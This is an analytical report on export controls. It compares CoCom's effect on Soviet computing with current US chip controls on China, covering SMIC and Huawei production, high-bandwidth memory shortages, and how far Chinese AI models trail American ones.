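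Allies are exposed to Chinese retaliation even when Washington is the main target. China has threatened to cut off rare earths to South Korean companies that send equipment containing them to American military contractors. It can also sanction individual firms or withhold approval for mergers. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of the simple chips that Nexperia finishes in China. European carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

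In the same month as the Nexperia ban, China announced its own version of the American extraterritorial rules. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the products' value. In November, China suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with the United States. An ally's exports could therefore need permission from both governments, and the ally could offend one by obeying the other.

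Retaliation also harms China, because it gives buyers of restricted minerals a reason to pay for new mines and refineries elsewhere, just as export controls give Chinese chipmakers a reason to pay for domestic tools. New mines and refineries take years to build, though, and a carmaker without parts may have to stop production within weeks. Governments could reduce this pressure by stockpiling minerals together and agreeing in advance to share supplies with any member that China singles out, an arrangement CoCom never needed.

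### The advantage of few suppliers

The present coalition's main advantage is that it is small. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make nearly all the most advanced chipmaking tools. Outside China, only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion lithography machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments can therefore close that market to China by themselves, whereas CoCom had to coordinate up to seventeen members and watch neutral countries.

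A small group also makes cheating easier to notice. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are enormous, few in number and dependent on the company's engineers, so the other governments would soon learn of a sale. Toshiba could point to similar French sales, but ASML cannot claim that a competitor would otherwise supply such a machine.

The coalition behind AI chip controls needs every member. CoCom could survive a French sale of milling machines, but the controls on lithography would largely fail if the Netherlands left. The lost sales also fall heavily on a few companies. ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company, so a Dutch minister who restricts its sales to China faces more opposition at home than one who restricts a minor industry.

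With so few governments involved, Washington could tailor its offers to each of them. It could, for example, fund research at ASML and Tokyo Electron or give the Dutch and Japanese governments a say in which Chinese factories to cut off. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best way to align controls, but it sets aside no money for the incentives. A deadline may get the Dutch to negotiate, as the de minimis rule did in 2023. They would have more reason to enforce the controls carefully if they had helped to write them.

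## Measuring what CoCom and Wassenaar slowed

The Soviet Union trailed the West in computing for nearly all of CoCom's existence, but export controls were not necessarily the cause. Soviet industry might have lagged because it could not buy Western machines, because its factories could not use them well, or because Soviet leaders preferred to spend money on other things. To measure how much the controls slowed Soviet computing, a researcher would need to know how fast it would have advanced without them, which nobody can observe.

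Researchers can partly make up for this by comparing controlled goods with similar uncontrolled ones. Suppose a country is eight years behind in a controlled type of machine and five years behind in a similar uncontrolled type. The three-year difference is a first estimate of the controls' effect, though probably too high, because governments tend to control the goods in which they are furthest ahead. Researchers could also check whether the gap grew when controls were tight and shrank when they were loose. But governments usually tighten controls during crises, when the target may also be changing its own spending.

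Western Europe faced no embargo on American computers, yet by the mid-1960s the United States had an overwhelming lead over every other country, and European computer companies struggled to compete even in their home markets. Part of the Soviet gap therefore came from how quickly American industry advanced.

### Estimates of the lead

The best-known estimates of CoCom's effect look more like expert judgements than the results of such comparisons. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed export control work at the US Defense Department, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which reports the estimate, does not make clear how much of that lead he credited to the controls.

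In a 1981 book on Soviet trade with the West, the economist Philip Hanson concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Lind and Mastanduno call the book authoritative but cite no estimate from it of the delay in years.

The 1985 paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in the mid-1980s. It attributes most of the Soviet progress to the Western chipmaking equipment that Soviet buyers had obtained. The paper includes a count of those machines, but the passage that gives the lead does not explain how it was measured.

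In other American estimates from the same years, the size of the Soviet lag varied widely by technology. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in computers' internal memory and at more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet military systems at generally about five years behind the West's, but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

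A lead in years is easier to picture as a difference in performance. If performance doubles every two years, the leading side has 2^(lead in years ÷ 2) times the performance of the other. The two-year doubling is only illustrative, since memory, processors and disks improved at different rates.

| Estimate | Technology | Lead | Performance ratio, if performance doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
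| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years | 2–6 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years | 32–64 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years | 4–8 |
| CIA, 1985 | Internal memory | At least 3 years | At least 3 |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years | More than 32 |
| Intelligence estimate, 1983 | Some areas of computing | Up to 15 years | Up to about 180 |

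The ratios are sensitive to the assumed doubling time. If performance doubled only every three years, a lead of 10 to 12 years would mean a ratio of 10 to 16 instead of 32 to 64.

Mountain and the Pentagon can hardly have been describing the same lead. If it shrank steadily from the Pentagon's figure of 10–12 years in 1975 to 4–6 years in 1985, it would still have been about eight to ten years in 1978, when Mountain wrote of two to five. The figures fit together better if Mountain meant that controls had added two to five years to a longer lead. In that case, controls would account for between about a fifth and three-fifths of the lead, which is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion about their effect.

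The Pentagon's figures also imply that Soviet chipmakers covered about 16 years of Western progress in ten, moving from the West's 1963–65 level in 1975 to its 1979–81 level in 1985. An industry that imports whole production lines might manage this, but it is hard to accept without knowing how the lead was measured.

American officials treated the shrinking lead as proof that the embargo leaked. If leaks did shrink the lead, that is also some of the best evidence that the embargo mattered. Smuggled machines could have closed six years of the gap only if lacking them had helped keep it open, so a CoCom with fewer leaks would presumably have preserved more of the lead.

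Electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips, might provide a fairer test than these overall estimates. Before 1980 it was not under export controls, and the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of it from the West. After Western governments restricted sales, Soviet buyers turned to smugglers. Comparing Soviet chip production before and after the restriction could show what it achieved.

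### How Soviet computing fell behind

The history of Soviet computers gives a better idea of where the gap came from. Seymour Goodman, who later led the Stanford study of performance limits, wrote in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) that Soviet engineers started out close to the leaders. Their MESM, which began working in 1951, was the first electronic computer in continental Europe that stored its own programs. The British had built one in 1949 and the Americans in 1950.

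CoCom was just beginning its work then. The gap widened over the next 15 years, but Goodman attributes this largely to Soviet choices. Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation. They favoured analog machines, which represent numbers as voltages or currents, partly because Soviet industry was good at making them. The country also had no equivalent of the American companies that sold businesses cash registers and typewriters, and later computers. In the United States, those business customers paid for much of the progress in memory, printers and storage.

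The Soviet armed forces did not make computers a high priority, and Goodman thinks they could have had better machines sooner if they had pressed for them. Their main digital computer, the M-20, went into production in about 1958 and still used vacuum tubes. A transistor version followed only in late 1964, even though knowledge of how to make transistors had spread quickly through the West. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 machines of both versions in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorized 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

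Moscow also restricted its own engineers' travel, which cut them off from the personal contacts through which much know-how spreads. CoCom's members did not block every sale, and the Soviet Union imported its first Western computer, a British Elliott 802, in 1959.

The Soviet Union had more trouble with the most powerful computers. Its best production machine, the BESM-6, appeared in 1965. The BESM-6's processor was about as fast as that of the American CDC 3600, but much less powerful than that of the CDC 6600, which Control Data had introduced in 1963–64. Slow memory and unreliable peripherals, including storage and printers, limited the machine further. Even so, until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other computer in regular Soviet production. Soviet factories built just over 150 BESM-6s in twelve years.

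The Soviet lag in the most powerful computers then grew. An American company delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect the Soviets to have one until at least nine years later, in 1985. Export controls probably mattered more for supercomputers than for ordinary computers. A weapons laboratory needs only a few supercomputers, so even a small number of sales would have helped the Soviets, and the United States refused some of the most important ones. But a Soviet manufacturer would still have needed better memory and storage to build its own.

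### Copying the IBM 360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger model without rewriting them. The Soviet Union introduced its own family, the Ural-10 series, at about the same time. It was hard to program and badly suited to business records, and Goodman doubts that Soviet factories made more than 1,000. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

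In the late 1960s the Soviet government and its East European allies decided to build a new family of IBM-compatible computers together, later known as Ryad. East German engineers had already begun work on such machines. The main attraction of compatibility was that the new computers could use existing software, on which IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes Ryad as essentially the whole Soviet and East European effort in general-purpose computers.

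Ryad's designers copied the instruction set of IBM's machines and the way their main parts connected, but not the individual circuits or IBM's manufacturing methods. Goodman thinks this was a real achievement, though it took as long as IBM had taken to develop the original and the resulting machines were less reliable.

The dates give a rough measure of the lag:

| IBM family | IBM's announcement | Start of Ryad production | Lag |
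|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1964 | 1972 for the first small model; 1977 for the largest | 8–13 years |
| System/370 | 1970 | 1979–82, as Goodman forecast | 9–12 years |

Counting from IBM's announcement makes both lags look somewhat longer than they were, because IBM also needed time to start production. But this affects both generations, and the lag did not clearly shrink from one to the next. That result is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that the microelectronics lead fell by about half in the same period. Soviet chips may have improved faster than complete computers, which also need good disks, printers and programs. If so, the shorter lead in chips would exaggerate how far the Soviets had caught up in usable computing.

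### Whether the Soviets could use what they got

People who doubt that CoCom held back the Soviet Union usually blame central planning instead. A Soviet computer factory had to meet a quota, often measured mainly by the number of central processors it made. Printers and disk drives mattered less, and service hardly counted. A manager who far exceeded the quota risked a higher one the next year.

Customers had to maintain their own machines and often modified them, so a program written for one computer might not run on another of the same model. Goodman judged that by the late 1970s the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could properly support.

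Of the goods in this history, software came closest to being uncontrolled. Goodman saw no effective way to keep IBM's programs from the Soviet bloc. Several bloc governments had legally bought small and medium-sized System/360s, which came with software and a chance to join IBM's main user group, and thousands of other customers had copies. Yet Goodman considered software the Soviet Union's greatest technical need in 1979. Soviet-bloc engineers had adapted IBM's operating systems but had not made wide use of its many application programs, because their machines had too little memory, too few people were trained, and some of the programs did not suit a planned economy. Export controls may have contributed to the shortage of memory, but they do not explain the other two problems.

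Hanson found a similar problem in the chemical industry, where Western companies sold the Soviets equipment openly. Even with these imports, the industry's managers remained dependent on foreign suppliers. In one case they made British exporters replace the instruction "open valve A" with directions to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise.

Thane Gustafson of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981) that a country's ability to use imported technology matters most in the long run. The benefits last only if the country can absorb the technology, spread it beyond a few showcase factories and use it to develop something new. The Pentagon partly agreed. In the same 1985 paper that warned of a shrinking lead, it attributed continued Soviet dependence to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy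 and isolation from the West.

The argument explains well why imports did not transform the Soviet economy, but it does not show that controls were useless. A country that cannot improve a machine itself has to keep buying newer ones, so a refusal to sell can hurt it more than it would hurt a country with a strong industry of its own. Companies in China or Japan might have found substitutes sooner if they had faced the same refusals.

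The argument is also weaker for the Soviet military, which had first claim on the best engineers and equipment. A weapons designer could benefit from one good machine even if nobody else in the country learned to use it. But the CIA thought Soviet weapons designers had generally avoided complex systems that needed advanced computers, so the computing gap may have hurt the military less than its size suggests. The agency expected this to change as Western weapons improved.

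### Did the controls cause the copying?

The historian Chris Miller, whose book *Chip War* Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying kept the Soviet chip industry behind. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies had moved on. If the embargo forced the Soviets to copy, CoCom may also have caused some of that delay.

However, companies that faced no embargo also copied IBM, because customers were more likely to leave IBM if they could keep their programs. The American company RCA did it first, and Japanese companies did it most successfully. Soviet officials were disappointed with their own family of computers and wanted to make an important strategic technology at home. Goodman also describes a general preference for designs that had already succeeded elsewhere. For these reasons, Soviet officials would probably have copied IBM even if they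 had been free to buy as many of its computers as they could afford.

The embargo better explains how hard the copying was. Japanese companies could work closely with American industry and buy its products freely. Soviet engineers had less contact with Western manufacturers and could not openly buy much of the equipment they needed to make advanced chips. This might explain part of the difference between Japan's success and Ryad's delays, but Japan also had competing companies and demanding customers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning.

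In chipmaking, the controls probably encouraged copying more directly. A factory that could not import enough chips or testing machines had a strong reason to take one apart and reproduce it. But Soviet rules also encouraged copying, because they required designers to compare their work with foreign equivalents at several stages, and officials who judge designs against a Western model will tend to approve those that resemble it.

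### China's chip industry under Wassenaar

China's chip industry offers a test of the looser controls that followed CoCom's closure in 1994. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for the US Senate, compared the most advanced chips that factories in China and the United States could make. It judged how advanced the chips were by feature size, the size of a chip's components in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Smaller features let a manufacturer fit more components on each chip.

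| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | China's size divided by the American size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The number of components that fit in a given area depends roughly on the square of these ratios. By that measure, the American advantage fell from about 73-fold in 1994–95 to about twofold in 2001–02. The lag in years also shrank, with Chinese factories reaching 0.35 microns four or five years after American ones and 0.18 microns two or three years after. GAO itself estimated that the gap shrank from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less.

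The relative gap grew during CoCom's last years and shrank sharply after CoCom ended, as one would expect if CoCom had been holding China back. But China's own policy changed at about the same time. From 1995 it greatly expanded its chipmaking through joint ventures and foreign investment, and offered foreign companies free land and low taxes. Five of its eight newest major factories were joint ventures, and foreign investors wholly owned the other three. The end of CoCom made it easier to equip these factories, but the table cannot show how many companies would have built them if CoCom had continued.

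Other Wassenaar members were not trying to slow China. GAO found that only the United States was concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Governments in Europe, Japan and the United States itself were licensing equipment at least two generations more advanced than Wassenaar's control threshold. A generation is one step down in feature size, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 microns.

In May 1998 the United States stopped the American company Emcore from selling a machine to a research institute in Hebei, because the institute might use it to make chips for missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent machine. The refusal cost Emcore a sale worth millions of dollars but can hardly have delayed the institute much.

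The United States refused few sales of chipmaking equipment and materials to China. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, it reviewed licence applications worth nearly $1.6 billion and denied about half a percent by value. Many licences limited what a factory could make or whom it could supply, but American officials in China had not checked any of this equipment in five years.

#### Was China supposed to stay two generations behind?

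A senior Commerce Department official told GAO in March 2001 that the United States used its controls to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced commercial factories. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that this was policy, and the regulations did not mention it. But in the same response, Commerce acknowledged limiting "certain exports" to two generations behind. The president of the American chip industry's trade association told a congressional commission that the controls had this aim and were not achieving it.

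Officials therefore seem to have had a working target they had never formally adopted or analysed. The government had not completed a study of whether China could buy the equipment elsewhere since 1987, so it had no good way to tell whether the target was achievable.

The Defense Department also disputed that China had come within a generation of the United States. It cited a press release from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and a 2001 RAND study. GAO replied that RAND had used data from 1997, while GAO's own auditors had collected figures from the factories in 2001 and checked them with SMIC's managers. GAO's evidence was more recent, though managers seeking customers and investors may overstate what their factories can do.

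#### What the narrowing gap measures

The audit measured what factories in China could make, not what Chinese companies could do by themselves. Chinese toolmakers could not yet produce equipment good enough for a modern chip factory, so the new plants depended on foreign machines. If foreign governments had stopped the supply, progress might have slowed sharply. The rapid catch-up under Wassenaar is therefore good evidence that a shared list does little when members keep approving sales, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if they all refused.

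Better chips also did not automatically mean better weapons. The F-22, the newest American fighter at the time, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make. Defence experts told GAO that China's arms industry still had trouble making complex systems work together.

In a 2008 follow-up audit, GAO found that China's factories had continued to improve but remained one generation behind. The gap had narrowed quickly between 1994 and 2002 and then stopped narrowing, even though Wassenaar's members still decided on sales separately. A country can get close to the leaders quickly by buying equipment that others developed, but catching up completely is evidently harder.

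### Did CoCom work?

Galeev and Sastry largely agree with Lind and Mastanduno about what happened under CoCom, though their verdicts differ. In their article calling for better tracking of exported chips, Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but they also describe its results as mixed and enforcement as its great weakness. Lind and Mastanduno accept in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls plausibly helped the West to stay ahead, while stressing that CoCom did not keep the Soviet Union from key technologies.

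The two verdicts rest mostly on different tests of success.

| Test of success | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep controlled technology out of the Soviet Union | CoCom failed for many important items |
| Preserve the West's lead in advanced technology | The lead survived, and controls probably contributed |
| Stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal | CoCom failed, in Lind and Mastanduno's view |

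Galeev and Sastry never define success, but they seem to have the second test in mind. They point out that the Soviet Union never developed a globally competitive computer company and that CoCom reinforced an American head start. If used alone, this test is too generous to CoCom, which would pass even if central planning had caused the entire Soviet lag.

The third test is too harsh. Soviet military power rested on nuclear weapons and huge conventional forces, much of which did not need the latest computers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense rated Soviet technology as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better in the materials, explosives and sensors used in tanks and artillery, and CoCom could not have changed that by withholding chips.

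Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". The evidence supports this conclusion well for ordinary computers, since the Soviets fell behind through their own choices and then struggled to use even the software they could get freely. The evidence that CoCom worked is stronger for chipmaking equipment and the most powerful computers, which the Soviets badly wanted and could not easily make. The controls probably caused some delay in these areas, but the published estimates are too inconsistent to say whether it was one year or five.

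## Measuring what the chip controls have slowed

In late 2026 China's chip factories were years behind Taiwan's, and its companies had a small fraction of the computing power of their American rivals. Yet its best AI models trailed the best American ones by only a few months. Whether the chip controls have slowed China depends on what is measured. As with Soviet computers, a gap does not show what caused it, and China was already behind in chipmaking in October 2022.

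### Making advanced chips

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. TSMC passed SMIC's present density in 2020, so SMIC is about six years behind. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Epoch expects TSMC to keep its twofold density advantage until at least 2030.

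Export controls probably contributed more to this gap than to any other, though the Dutch government had withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, before the October 2022 rule.

SMIC also seems to lose more chips to defects. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of a die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason, accepting some loss of performance.

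SMIC can now make a large number of dies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. It also forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory is now the bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is about two generations behind the leaders and has only begun to produce this kind of memory in quantity. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 shows how few of its chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

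| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The memory shortage is good evidence that the controls are having an effect, because without them Samsung and SK Hynix could sell high-bandwidth memory to Huawei. Huawei's supply would still be limited, because this memory is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia plans to reduce the memory in its flagship chip next year.

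Chinese toolmakers have gained the most from the controls. The news site The Decoder reports that China now expects chipmakers to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, is testing etching machines on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre production lines. China still has no replacement for ASML's best machines, and Epoch does not expect one until after 2030.

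### The chips China makes

The Ascend 950 calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Its better version has slightly faster memory than the H100, so it compares better when running finished models than when training new ones.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

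This comparison makes China look worse off than it is. Nvidia supplies most of the world, while Huawei mainly supplies China, where Cambricon, Alibaba and others also design AI chips. Still, Huawei cannot meet the demand it has. In September 2026 it brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, to early 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company also admitted supply could not keep up.

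### The computing power Chinese firms can use

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total computing power for AI by the end of 2025. That implies China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s, compared with about five million for Google alone.

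Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Nvidia's accounts give a very rough estimate of how much the controls have reduced China's AI computing power. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other restricted destinations had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying a share near that level, it would have about twice its present share of the world's AI computing power. But the revenue figure includes sales to other countries, and some Chinese customers were probably buying early because they expected tighter rules.

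These figures count only chips inside China, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates the amount available to them at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure. The low estimate would add a third to China's own stock, and the high one would bring the total to more than five times that stock. Any estimate of how much computing power Chinese developers have therefore involves guessing about a large part of it. The November 2026 rule on remote computing should reduce the amount they can rent from new data centres, if the United States can enforce it.

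### The gap between the best models

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by how long ago an American model reached the same test scores. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed and available only through their developers' services. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag between open and closed models using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached about 3.4 months earlier.

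Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In cybersecurity, an October 2026 analysis listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* studies puts them six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

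The choice of test matters because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. An estimate of three or four months may therefore understate the gap in ordinary use. Public comparisons also leave out any American models that their developers have not released.

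The gap has narrowed while the controls have tightened. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that open-weight models were almost ten months behind in December 2024 and about two to three and a half months behind by June 2026. The controls may still have slowed China, since the gap might have closed completely without them. But unless China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, the controls cannot have delayed its best models so far by more than the gap itself, which is three to ten months on these measures.

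### Why a large gap in chips produces a small gap in models

AI developers' computing power grows so fast that even a large disadvantage amounts to a fairly short delay. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose that better methods also cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. The leader's effective computing power then grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year. If both sides use the same methods and grow at the same rate, the follower's delay is:

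delay in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective computing power)

The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. That disadvantage could by itself explain a gap of about one year (ln(7.2) ÷ ln(7.5) ≈ 0.98), but the measured gaps are shorter.

Part of the difference may come from how each country uses its chips. American companies divide theirs among several competing developers and a very large number of customers. A Chinese company can put a larger share into one model, but it then runs fewer experiments and gives customers slower or more limited service. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch, though lower prices also help explain this.

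Chinese developers have also worked hard on efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China and could sell there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese researchers published more papers on compressing models and running them efficiently, relative to American researchers, after October 2022. Because the study compares numbers of papers, the result could partly reflect China's growing output of AI research overall.

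#### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that somebody else has paid for. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. If the stronger model learned to solve a type of problem by attempting each example 100 times and keeping the attempts that worked, the developer can train on the successful solutions without having to generate the failed ones.

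In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. No public study separates the effect of distillation from that of better methods.

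Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader, because it requires a stronger model to copy. It can shorten China's lag to a few months but cannot easily put China ahead. Chip controls do little to prevent it, since the copying happens through an ordinary online service. American companies could limit it by identifying customers and blocking suspicious patterns of questions, though this would somewhat inconvenience legitimate users.

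### The case that the controls already bind

Chinese developers have said they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In a December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. These statements are fairly credible, because a Chinese company gains little at home by admitting that American restrictions hurt it.

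Domestic chips have not fully solved the problem. Epoch reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, but Chinese developers are learning to use it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

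Tech Policy Press published an argument that China has a great deal of computing power, much of it unused. China could still be short of the computing power needed for leading models, because their developers cannot make much use of slow chips scattered across many small data centres. But the unused capacity suggests that some of China's difficulties come from poor planning and weak software, which the controls did not cause.

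There is strong evidence that the controls restrict Chinese developers' computing power, but weak evidence that they have greatly delayed those developers' best models.

### The case that they will bind more later

Many supporters of the controls expect the main effect to come later. Developers need more computing power each year, so old stockpiles soon fall short. If needs grow 2.5-fold a year, chips that meet all of a developer's needs now will meet 40% of them after one year and about 6% after three.

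Nvidia is also improving faster than Huawei. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2% as much in 2027, even if Huawei made four million chips that year.

Epoch's lower forecast, about 1% in 2028, counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. At half an H100 each, those 750,000 chips alone would equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's output this year. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but the company could change those plans if it runs short of fast memory.

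The forecast also implies that the worst period for China may be fairly short. CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory could rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make chips equal to 12–18 million H100s in 2030, or 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would be about 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, but not enough to catch up.

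Another problem is that people have made versions of this argument for several years, while the gap in models has narrowed. It may still be right, because until recently Chinese companies had stockpiled memory, chips designed to comply with the rules, and fairly free access to foreign data centres. All three are now running out or becoming harder to get, so the next two years will test the argument better than the last four did.

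### The case that they speed up Chinese production

Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk an expensive production line on an untested domestic machine. A former Naura employee told The Decoder that Chinese factories gave domestic suppliers a real chance only after the American restrictions of 2023. Domestic chip suppliers have benefited in the same way. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated.

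These sales figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because if a government bans the leading foreign product, domestic companies will gain market share even if their products do not improve. The better question is whether Chinese companies innovate more than they would have without the controls.

#### Studies with a comparison group

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

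| Outcome, compared with the other firms | Change |
|---|---|
| Value of restricted goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of the same goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Applications related to the restricted goods, by Chinese suppliers of those goods | +361% |

This is the best available evidence that export controls can stimulate innovation in the target country. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which products to drop partly by their military importance and availability elsewhere. More patents do not prove that the firms learned to make the goods they had lost access to. The 2007 rule also covered many ordinary industrial goods, most of which are probably far easier to replace than an EUV machine.

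*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese firms on the U.S. Entity List with similar firms that were never listed or had not yet been listed. Being put on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but did not significantly change measures of whether a firm was likely to survive. The data cannot show whether a firm moved business to a new sister company, so the true losses may be smaller. Only about one in eight of the Chinese firms on the list had enough data to study.

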